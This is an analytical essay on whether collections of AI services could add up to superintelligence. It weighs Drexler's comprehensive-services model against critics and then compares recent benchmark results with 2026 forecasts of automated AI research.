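Drexler argued that narrow services can add up to general intelligence if software can match each task to a suitable service, split tasks that are too big for one service, and build any missing service. Suppose a company asks for a cheap solar-powered pump for farms with sand-filled wells. The example is invented, but its steps follow Drexler's account of engineering design.

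A conversational service first asks what the company needs. A second service turns the answers into a technical specification, such as how many litres a day the pump must lift, from what depth and at what price. The system then has to find services that can design such a thing. Drexler suggested describing every task and every service by a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that similar tasks and services have similar vectors. A common measure of similarity is

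similarity = (t · s) / (|t| × |s|)

Here t · s is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists, and |t| and |s| are the lengths of the vectors. If the task is (3, 4), a motor-design service at (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96, while a poetry-translation service at (4, −3) scores 0. Vectors used in practice have tens to thousands of numbers. The online retailer Alibaba was already searching billions of products and customers this way when Drexler wrote.

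A coordinating service then assigns the hydraulics, motor, electronics and casing to different services. Each proposes a design, simulates it, scores it against the specification and tries again. The parts affect one another, since a stronger motor needs a larger solar panel, which may push the price over the limit. The coordinator therefore has to pass changes along and sometimes ask the company which requirement it would give up. Finished designs go into a shared library for later projects. Drexler pointed out that human engineers organise their work in much this way.

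Suppose no existing service can predict how quickly sand will wear out the pump. Drexler pictured all possible tasks as a floor and services as tiles on it, so this task falls in a gap between tiles. The system might adapt a nearby service, perhaps one that predicts wear in pipelines, with some extra training. If nothing is close enough, a service that builds services can train a new one. If that fails, slower and more expensive services can do the AI research needed to find a better method. The first customer has to wait, but the next one can use the new service immediately.

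Matching is the most plausible step because companies already do it at scale. Coordination and construction are less plausible. If nobody has recorded how sand wears out this kind of pump, someone must run pumps in sandy water for months to find out, however clever the service builder is. A builder that could make a good service for any task would already have most of what people mean by general intelligence.

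Drexler's conclusion is therefore close to true by definition. He described general intelligence as the capacity to learn and apply an indefinitely broad range of abilities, and comprehensive AI services as the capacity to develop and apply an indefinitely broad range of services. He said the two ideas differ mainly in terminology and concreteness, and that his doesn't assume a single agent. But these definitions don't specify how well the work is done. A collection of services could design any pump or vaccine and draft any contract, but do each job only as well as a competent professional.

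### Fast, numerous or better

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014). These help show what a full range of expert-level services would and wouldn't achieve.

| Form | Meaning | Would expert-level services reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Does everything a human mind can do, but much faster | Yes, where the work doesn't have to wait for the outside world |
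| Collective | Combines many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group | Yes, on problems that divide into parts |
| Quality | Thinks far better than people do, and at least as fast | Not by being fast and numerous alone |

Drexler expected speed to come almost automatically with competence. He estimated how a computer that performed a quadrillion operations per second, and cost about $150,000 in 2017, compared with a human brain:

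capacity ratio = share of the brain a task needs / share of the computer it needs

Recognising objects in ten images a second took about 0.001% of such a computer's capacity. Drexler guessed that the equivalent work takes about 0.1% of the brain's, which would give the computer 100 times the brain's capacity. Similar reasoning gave ratios of about 100 for translation and 1,000 for speech recognition.

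The weak part of the calculation is the brain's share, which he had to guess. He noted that other researchers, who tried to match nerve activity to computer operations, had reached far lower ratios, in one case a ten-millionth. His programs were also tiny compared with the language models that now do office work. His practical conclusion has held up better than the numbers. When an AI system can do a computer task, it usually does it faster than a person. Claude, for example, spent two hours on a fault that would have taken an engineer two or three days.

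Numbers come easily too. A person needs decades to become an expert, and the next person has to start again from the beginning. A company trains a service once and can then run as many copies as it has chips. Copies help most when the work divides into parts that they can do at the same time and check separately. They can also make up for individual weakness by trying repeatedly. If each attempt at a problem has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

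1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one correct answer, and 5,000 give more than 99%. But someone or something has to recognise the correct answer. A program may be able to do that in mathematics, but a company that asks for 1,000 business strategies may have no quick way to find the one good strategy among them. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts aren't fully independent. If the model has no chance of producing the necessary idea, running more copies doesn't help.

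A quality superintelligence would have ideas and skills that no amount of ordinary expert effort could produce. Bostrom compared its advantage over people to people's advantage over other animals. A million chimpanzees would not produce a theory of gravity even in a million years. It is much less clear that any problem is similarly out of reach for a million human experts working at high speed, and nobody has been able to test this.

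Whether fast, numerous services count as superintelligent therefore depends on how one judges performance. A system that does in an afternoon what the best laboratory does in ten years greatly exceeds human performance on any measure that includes time. If only the quality of the final result matters, and people may take as long as they like, it only equals them. Even the demanding definition used by Genewein and colleagues, which compares AI with large organisations, doesn't clearly require quality superintelligence, because a large enough collection of fast experts could outperform a company.

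Broad knowledge can also improve the quality of a service's work. Drexler's imagined translator would have deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. No human translator knows all of these fields, so the combined service could catch errors that every human translator would miss. Many research problems require applying a method from one field to a question from another, and few people know both fields.

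Bostrom argued that each of the three forms could eventually create the other two. Fast and numerous AI researchers could, for example, design a system that thinks better than they do. If he is right, the distinction matters less in the long run. However, his argument includes no dates, and it depends on the researchers being able to find the better design. How long this step would take depends on the same conditions that determine whether AI research can keep accelerating.

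### Would one general agent do better?

Drexler's best-known critics questioned the form of advanced AI he described more than its power. They thought a single general agent would outperform a collection of services with limited tasks, resources and time. In *Comments on CAIS*, Richard Ngo (2019) argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that could compete with a unified agent.

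Ngo's main argument was that many difficult tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his criticism, he needed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. That impression came from conversations, essays and years of background knowledge, and it changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would form such an understanding and pass it to another that wrote essays, since a summary would lose things that the writer didn't yet know were important.

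Designing the pump raises the same difficulty in a milder form. A good engineer might notice that the farmers could use a much smaller pump if they stored water in a tank. A service that receives only the motor's specification can't suggest this, because the tank is outside its task. The coordinator might, but only if it understands farming and pumps about as well as the engineer does.

Drexler replied that a single system has to do the same subtasks, and that combining them in one system only hides how they fit together. His example was a translation program in which a managing component sent sentence fragments to a few of several thousand small networks. The small networks specialised during training without anyone assigning them roles.

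The example shows that division of labour can be efficient, but it supports Ngo's view at least as much as Drexler's. Ngo accepted that an advanced system might consist of modules, but he disputed that people would specify, or even understand, what each module did, because learned divisions had already beaten human-designed ones. The small networks in the example had specialised in odd features of grammar and meaning that no engineer would have listed as separate services.

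Ngo also argued that if many services need the same abilities, such as reading, planning and common sense, it is more efficient to build those abilities once. Developers have done this with general-purpose models. He thought that whichever service assigned work to the others would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to follow its plans over long periods. Such an overseer would resemble the general agent that Drexler wanted to do without. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too. If so, they disagree about how much performance the system would lose by being divided. Nobody has measured that loss for large projects.

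Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes a related case against AI that only gives advice. Its economic argument is that a person who has to approve each financial trade limits the speed of the whole system, so competitors who remove the person can go faster. In chess matches between human-computer teams, the people at first chose most of the moves, then selected among the computer's suggestions, and by about 2007 were losing games through their own errors, including misplaced mouse clicks.

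Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A program that predicts which chemicals will work as drugs learns from whatever data people give it. An agent can choose which chemicals to test next, and will learn more from each test if it picks the ones it is least sure about. Agents can also decide how long to think, when to look something up and which examples to train on. Branwen reasons that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose not to act.

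That last step holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps, as Branwen acknowledges. With a limited budget, a simple predictor may still perform better. But the argument broadly fits what happened, since language models became far more useful for research once they could run code and see the results, which is a form of acting.

Neither part refutes Drexler, because his services can include agents. An agent that designs a pump, orders the parts and then stops is a bounded service. He accepted that AI would make the decisions where speed matters, as in trading or missile defence. For strategic decisions, he thought a system that could make excellent choices could also offer people excellent options, and that they would lose little by taking a day to pick one. Chess doesn't settle this, because a game has a fixed clock and a clear winner, while a company choosing a ten-year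 plan has neither. However, if the company's board always accepts the AI's first option, it adds little except delay.

Wide-ranging services could come first, as Drexler expects, because systems assembled from parts tend to arrive earlier and need less computation. General agents could still overtake them later, as his critics argue. Ngo himself found it plausible that services would replace people in most difficult jobs well before a single system surpassed people at everything. He imagined a program that learned from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as they do.

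This dispute matters less to the question of superintelligence than it seems to, because if general agents do turn out to be better, that is a reason to expect more capable AI. Drexler also accepted that comprehensive services could build a superintelligent agent for anyone who asked, unless something prevented it. Services that can build a better agent won't stay behind it for long. The critics' arguments matter more for a collection of services that isn't yet comprehensive, because dividing work among them may make the collection less capable than their combined abilities would suggest.

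### Tasks with a ceiling

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that there are few real-world tasks in which AI could far outperform people, as it does in chess, because human limits rarely matter that much. Some tasks are hard because the world is unpredictable, and more intelligence doesn't make it predictable. This doubt applies equally to services and agents.

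Suppose the best possible forecaster, using all the information that exists, would call 72% of close elections correctly, and trained teams of people already call 70% correctly. Even a perfect AI forecaster would be only two percentage points more accurate than those teams. It might be faster and cheaper, but the gap in ability would be nothing like the gap between a human and a chimpanzee. If many tasks are like this, AI can't greatly exceed the best people in practically all cognitive work, because on those tasks they already perform close to the limit.

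This is a good objection to the assumption that more intelligence can always produce better results. It is weaker as a forecast, since people usually can't tell how close they are to the best possible performance. Human players did not know how much better chess could be played until computers played it. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is unusually easy to test because they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

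Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in an interview with the French magazine Alliancy (2026), *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. He has long argued that a system needs to learn how the physical world behaves, which text describes poorly.

If LeCun is right, services built on language models will keep failing at certain kinds of work, however many services there are. Drexler's model partly avoids this problem because it doesn't require services to run on any particular kind of AI. A coordinator could send a physical problem to a different kind of AI, if someone invents one. But then progress on that work would depend on a scientific discovery, and extrapolating the spread of today's services would be little help in predicting when that will happen.

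### Where AI has passed the experts

The strongest evidence that AI exceeds expert level comes from mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level problems with answers that a program can check. At its release in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch said the test could no longer distinguish between the best models.

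The two scores come from slightly different tests. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected Tier 4 set of 43 problems in June 2026. But the corrections can't account for a rise from 5% to nearly 100%. Specialists wrote the problems, so people could already solve them individually, but probably no single mathematician could solve almost all of them, because they come from so many different branches. The higher score therefore shows breadth and speed beyond any individual, but doesn't prove an ability that no person has.

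New theorems would be better evidence of quality. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The manuscripts include a result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of geometric objects, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Mathematicians had worked on both subjects for generations.

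Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. For those, people mainly need to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. OpenAI warned that the results without such a proof could contain errors. The number 722 shouldn't count for much by itself, since a correct theorem can be trivial and a fast system running as many copies is best at generating many candidates. A few important theorems that hold up under careful checking would count for more than all the rest.

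Even those wouldn't clearly separate better thinking from more thinking. A model that tries a million approaches may find a proof that a mathematician could have found given a thousand years. One way to tell would be to check whether the proof depends on a new concept that experts then find useful elsewhere. That would suggest insight, whereas a long and clever combination of known methods would suggest a very effective search.

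AI's success at persuasion was less expected, and it bears directly on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The study is a preprint by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford University.

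A threefold difference between AI and professionals is hard to reconcile with the idea that people were already close to the limit. But although giving to charity costs donors money, it isn't clearly against their interests, since they may be glad they gave. The experiment is therefore evidence against the general idea behind the prediction, but it doesn't quite test the prediction as worded. It also compared AI with individual experts, while Narayanan and Kapoor meant teams with tools.

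### Where it still falls short

The same models do much worse on long jobs with many parts. The best published agent completed 15.8% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a standard a client would accept. OpenAI's agents finished 35% of their researchers' four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. When agents tried to answer the questions behind two unpublished research papers, the original authors rejected both results.

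These failures matter more than a success in mathematics for a claim about practically all cognitive work, because a person who can prove theorems but can't produce a usable floor plan is a specialist. Some of the failures, such as the misshapen 3D model of a bathroom behind GPT-5.5's attractive picture, fit LeCun's view quite well. Others, including missing files and unfinished work, look more like poor organisation, which better software around the model might fix.

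ARC-AGI-3 shows how much that software can matter. The test puts a model into small interactive games without telling it the rules or the goal, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave the best model 0.5% when it came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores that the foundation gave Astra on the same day in September.

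| Software around the model | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard set-up, the same for every company | 62.7% |
| A set-up using OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context | 99.9% |

A model's context is the text it can take into account at one time, and in a long game the model has to keep track of what it has already tried. The Next Web reported the difference between the two scores under the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The standard score is the right one for comparing models, and ARC Prize treats it that way. The higher score may be more relevant for Drexler's purposes, since a service includes the harness, which is the software around the model.

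Either score is evidence against the view that language models would never learn from unfamiliar situations, since the models could barely play six months earlier. But people solve every game, so even a perfect score would only match human performance. Each game also gives quick feedback on whether a move worked, which the floor plan did not.

### When research skill runs ahead

AI does best on tasks with results that are easy to check, so faster AI research may improve some capabilities more than others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving scores on AI research tests, from the broad capabilities that most economically valuable tasks require. The feedback loop in AI research needs only narrow capabilities, and better algorithms may improve broad ones much less.

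If b is the percentage by which broad capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, then, with everything else fixed,

growth of broad capability = b × growth of algorithmic efficiency

Suppose efficiency grows by 4% a month and b is 0.5, so broad capability grows by 2% a month. If automated research doubles efficiency growth to 8%, but b falls to 0.25 because the new algorithms mostly help with code, broad capability still grows by 2%. A client who uses the services to redesign a bathroom would notice no change in the pace of progress, even though researchers inside the laboratory would see it double.

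A difference of this kind is already visible in the tests. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the best result went from one success for every 19 failures to about 40 successes for every failure, a more than 700-fold increase in the odds of success. On the Remote Labor Index, it went from one success for every 39 failures to one for about every five, an increase of about sevenfold. The comparison is crude, because the best published freelance result comes from an earlier model than GPT-6 Astra, the periods aren't identical and both tests changed along the way. But correcting for these differences is unlikely to close so large a gap.

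Some skills that a model learns from programming may transfer to other work, since planning an experiment, noticing that a result looks wrong and changing course are useful in most professions. Better research could also produce a new way to train models on work that no program can score. In that case, broad capabilities might lag for a while and then catch up quickly.

The skills that improve fastest may instead depend on having a score, as a chess program's do. A laboratory could then have systems that are superhuman at optimising code but no better than before at deciding which product to build. Its services would become superintelligent only in fields where results are easy to check.

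To distinguish these cases, a laboratory could train two versions of the same model, giving only one a large amount of extra reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Both would attempt work from unrelated professions that neither had trained on, such as tutoring a struggling pupil or planning a building renovation, and experienced people would judge the results without knowing which version produced them. If the extra training improved the results substantially, and did so again in the next generation of models, progress in research skill would be good evidence of progress elsewhere.

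Laboratories probably have much of the necessary data already, because they compare versions of their models all the time. The simplest sign visible from outside would be that progress on a test of long, messy work speeds up soon after progress on coding tests does. The test would need to keep its projects and set-up fixed. It should also include decisions that take months to prove right or wrong, because a model that is good only at quick, checkable tasks would be least able to do well on those.

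## What do forecasters infer from the trends?

In November 2026, several people who study AI research closely expected AI to take over that research during 2027. Other forecasters predicted that AI would first outperform skilled professionals at all kinds of desk work around 2050. The gap is partly because the forecasters disagree about the pace of progress, but much of it arises because they are predicting different events.

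### From a time horizon to a date

METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in March 2026. If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the wait for any longer horizon is

months = doubling time × log₂(target / 16 hours)

| Length of task | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months (May 2027) | 24 months (March 2028) |
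| A work-year (2,000 hours) | 7 | 28 months (July 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |

The starting point is uncertain too. METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, so even at the faster pace, extrapolating from them gives dates 15 months apart.

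None of these is a date for superintelligence. A model with a work-month horizon would still fail half of the METR-style tasks that take a person a month of work, and it might do much worse at a month of management or design. In May 2025, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* similarly criticized readers who took METR's trend to mean that AI could replace most workers, or at least most remote ones, within five years.

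Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace even programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this a huge weakness of their earlier method and doubt whether any finite horizon would be enough. Even with no new evidence about AI, lowering the assumed requirement from three years to one makes the forecast date about six months earlier at the faster pace.

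They now prefer to extrapolate the uplift that AI gives a company's engineers. They estimate how long uplift minus 1 takes to double, because an uplift of 1 means no help. If uplift is 2 today and full automation of coding corresponds to 9, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 8, which takes three doublings. Uplift is closer to what they are trying to forecast, but developers badly misjudged it in METR's first trial.

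### What the forecasts are about

Eli Lifland and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, define two of their milestones by whether a company would rather give up human workers or AI. An automated coder exists once the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher exists roughly when a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. People could still be doing useful work at either milestone, because the company only has to value the AI more.

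The project's next milestone, "top-expert-dominating AI", is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would have to greatly exceed them, so a forecast of this milestone is not quite a forecast of superintelligence.

Anthropic's Jack Clark made a narrower forecast in the essay that *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* discusses. He predicted a system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved, but that successor might be only slightly better. OpenAI's date for an automated AI researcher is a company goal, and its staff may not consider it the most likely date. A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Clark, considered when AI could automate research projects that take months. Exame reported the paper's date as based on "tentative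 extrapolations". METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* had said only that agents might match people on such projects in under a decade.

Broader surveys ask about general ability. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus predict when an AI system will pass fixed lists of tests. One test for its "first general AI system" is assembling a model car, a skill that AI research doesn't require. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, required AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The superforecasters it surveyed are people with unusually good records on earlier forecasting questions.

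AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, and Grace and colleagues published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander used a threshold lower than the survey's, AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

| Forecast | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
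| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI able to build its successor alone | About 30% by 2027, over 60% by end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Goal of March 2028 |
| Hinton, Bengio and others, September 2026 | Months-long research projects | Possibly by mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
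| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Alexander, 2026 | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are conditional on such AI arriving before 2100, which its panel considered 80% likely. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) that it arrives by 2050, though combining two medians this way is only approximate.

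Wording can matter even more than conditions. Grace and colleagues also asked when AI could fully automate every occupation, and the median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median answer for every task. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Since they aren't, I wouldn't rely heavily on either.

### Who changed their minds in November

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts the most. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. Five days after METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

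A doubled pace explains only part of a revision that large. If the milestone was four years away at the old pace, doubling the pace would put it two years away, in late 2028. For it to arrive in 2027, the pace must also keep rising, or today's models must be closer to the milestone than Lifland had thought. Lifland and his colleagues based the revision on several kinds of evidence, and METR's report contributed more than any other.

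In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in August 2025 that full automation of AI research before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough that pushed progress above the trend. The following spring, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he said that a genuine fourfold productivity gain would make him radically shorten his forecasts, but he questioned what Anthropic's figure meant. He expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After METR's report, according to Rodriguez, he said he had been seriously wrong and called the report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. She adds that Buck Shlegeris now sees about a one-in-three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year.

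Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training chatbots and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two. Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that AI will start to automate AI research, as it has already begun to automate mathematics.

Zvi Mowshowitz changed his mind less than the other forecasters did. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many of the others were catching up with evidence they should have taken seriously months earlier, and he worries that some have now overreacted.

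Karthik Tadepalli moved in both directions. He had checked METR's finding and largely confirmed it, but on 22 November Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, wrote that he had become less and less comfortable with that position. One of his objections is that if researchers really worked seven times as fast with AI, Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. His figures fit a simple rule:

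speed of a team ∝ √(number of researchers)

If speed grows with the square root of headcount, a company would need 49 times as many people to work seven times as fast without AI. A company that AI makes seven times as fast could therefore give up all but 1/49 of its staff and still match its speed without AI. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 40% of their team, which by the same rule implies that they work only 1/√0.6, or about 1.3, times as fast. However, Tadepalli notes that the alternative in OpenAI's question was the older model GPT-5.2, so this estimate leaves out the help that model already gave. The estimate is a useful check on a guess of 12 times, but it probably understates the total speedup.

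These revisions are not independent evidence, because they respond to the same heavily redacted report and many of the people making them know one another well. Cotra (2026), for example, thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help or comments in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small community whose premises remain hotly contested, and reports that most people even within it expect extreme risks to be a few years away.

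### Does one speed-up lead to another?

If acceleration compounds, Cotra writes in a subtitle, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Rodriguez uses a sequence to show how the dates could be so close. Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in the year to October 2026. If each further two years' worth took half as long as the one before (six months, then three months, then six weeks), any number of these steps would fit into twelve months, because 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … never exceeds 12.

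METR's finding fits this sequence, but it fits equally well with a pace that doubles once and then stays constant. In that case, ten years of progress at the old rate would take five years. The measurement covers one change of pace and is too uncertain to show whether a second has begun.

The same assumption changes the dates that forecasters infer from time horizons. If every doubling takes four months, a work-year horizon arrives after 28 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, a work-year horizon arrives after 21 months and the horizon becomes infinite after 40. If each later doubling takes 10% longer instead, a work-year horizon arrives after 38 months. Two forecasters who agree about every model released so far could therefore disagree by almost a year and a half about when a work-year horizon will arrive.

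Tadepalli sees Google DeepMind's recovery as evidence against strong compounding. If better internal models were the main cause of faster progress, OpenAI and Anthropic should have kept pulling ahead. Instead, Google's Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon matched or nearly matched the best public models. He accepts that Google's internal models are probably still behind. A rival can also catch up by copying ideas or spending more, so the recovery is stronger evidence against a permanent lead than against acceleration itself.

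### Benchmarks and real tasks

Ramez Naam thinks the extrapolations start from the wrong numbers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares them with records of AI use inside two companies. AI systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. On METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview had reached the same success rate on four-hour tasks early in the year. Naam calculates that estimates based on capability scores are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

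If horizons grow as fast in real work as on tests, a 33-fold gap is only five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. At that pace, starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, AI would reach an 80% horizon of a work-month in late 2029. At one doubling every seven months, it would get there in early 2032. Naam doesn't expect growth even that fast, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the test-based extrapolations predicted.

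Part of the gap may come from differences in how task time is measured. METR times programmers with general skills, but a specialist who knows the system can be up to ten times as fast. Correcting for a factor of ten would leave a gap of about 3.3 times, equal to seven months of progress at the faster pace. The growth rate is a more serious problem for fast forecasts, but it covers only a few months, and researchers may have changed what they asked AI to do during that time.

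Naam's figures make a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 look less likely, but they don't rule out the speed-up METR found, which came mainly from AI assisting people.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, has often argued that they fail unpredictably on cases unlike their training data. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence, according to Expansión. Unpredictable failures support a late date for superintelligence only if they persist as models improve. The clearest sign that they don't persist would be high reliability on long tasks, but the published evidence is weakest there.

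### Will the cheap gains run out?

Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. He has argued that recent progress came mainly from using more computation each time a model answers. Running a model ten times as long on a question costs a company roughly ten times as much, and the next gain requires another tenfold increase. If so, progress should soon return to its pace before 2024. Greenblatt has disputed Ord's reading.

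*METR Time Horizons* forecast a slowdown for a related reason. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of training, so companies could expand it cheaply. If it takes 1% of a training budget, making it ten times as large raises the whole budget by 9%. Once it takes half, the same tenfold increase makes the whole budget five and a half times as large. Progress that depended on cheap expansion would therefore slow before companies ran short of chips.

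Total compute has limits too. Alexander thinks a worldwide shortage around 2028 could hold progress back more than he expects, and *METR Time Horizons* notes that continuing to scale up after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. Forecasters who expect automation in 2027 think it will come before these limits matter. If it comes two or three years later than they expect, AI researchers would have to make up for slower growth in compute with better ideas.

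According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's speed-up. Their analysis does not establish how much came from AI. If faster input growth caused most of the speed-up, the speed-up should fade when that growth slows.

### After AI takes over the research

Mowshowitz expects a superhuman AI researcher to lead quickly to AI that is better than people at everything, because companies would use the AI researcher to build better AI. In the AI Futures Project's model, this second milestone is a further stage of AI research, so evidence that research is speeding up moves the forecast dates for both milestones earlier.

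Tadepalli replies that many people with long forecasts reject this connection. They think general ability depends on data from outside AI research, which faster researchers can't simply produce. METR's report covers only progress towards automating AI research, so it gives these people no reason to expect the later stage to be quick. Tadepalli finds their view plausible but says he hasn't studied it enough to take a side. I think this is his strongest argument, because it would hold even if METR's estimate were exactly right.

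Widespread use would take longer still. Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI would go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them in under three years, and a 50% chance that it would do so in under ten. Someone who waited for mass unemployment as a sign of superintelligence might therefore notice superintelligence years late.

### How earlier forecasts have done

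Kokotajlo's 2021 post *What 2026 Looks Like* described the next five years of AI. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Alexander judged the post remarkably accurate, apart from a few errors: it placed American chip export restrictions and AI's success at the board game Diplomacy too late, and it predicted a wave of AI propaganda that hadn't materialised. Alexander was not a neutral judge, because he was then working with Kokotajlo on the sequel.

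In that sequel, the scenario *AI 2027*, AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed its forecast for full automation of coding back by three to five years, partly because the group now expected less help from AI before then. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's report in November then suggested that the early help from AI was larger than the forecasters had come to believe.

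On that measure, progress was five months ahead of the original scenario. By Naam's measure, the real research tasks AI could do were less than a hundredth as long as the scenario predicted. Both can be true because the scenario overestimated how long AI would need to be able to work alone before it sped up research that much. *METR Time Horizons* made a similar mistake, guessing that research speed would double only once horizons reached about six months, which it expected no earlier than 2028.

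Greenblatt has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. He thought very fast progress was plausible in 2025, perhaps reaching an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5's horizon was less than half that. He then expected too little progress in 2026. His record suggests that even careful forecasters who revise often can be wrong about the next twelve months.

Surveyed experts have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. But experts who underestimate benchmark scores may still be right that general ability is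 far off, if high scores turn out to indicate less about general ability than people assumed.

Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* found the company's description of this too vague in key respects to establish exactly what it meant, so Greenblatt had to fill in the missing details himself before he could assess the forecast.
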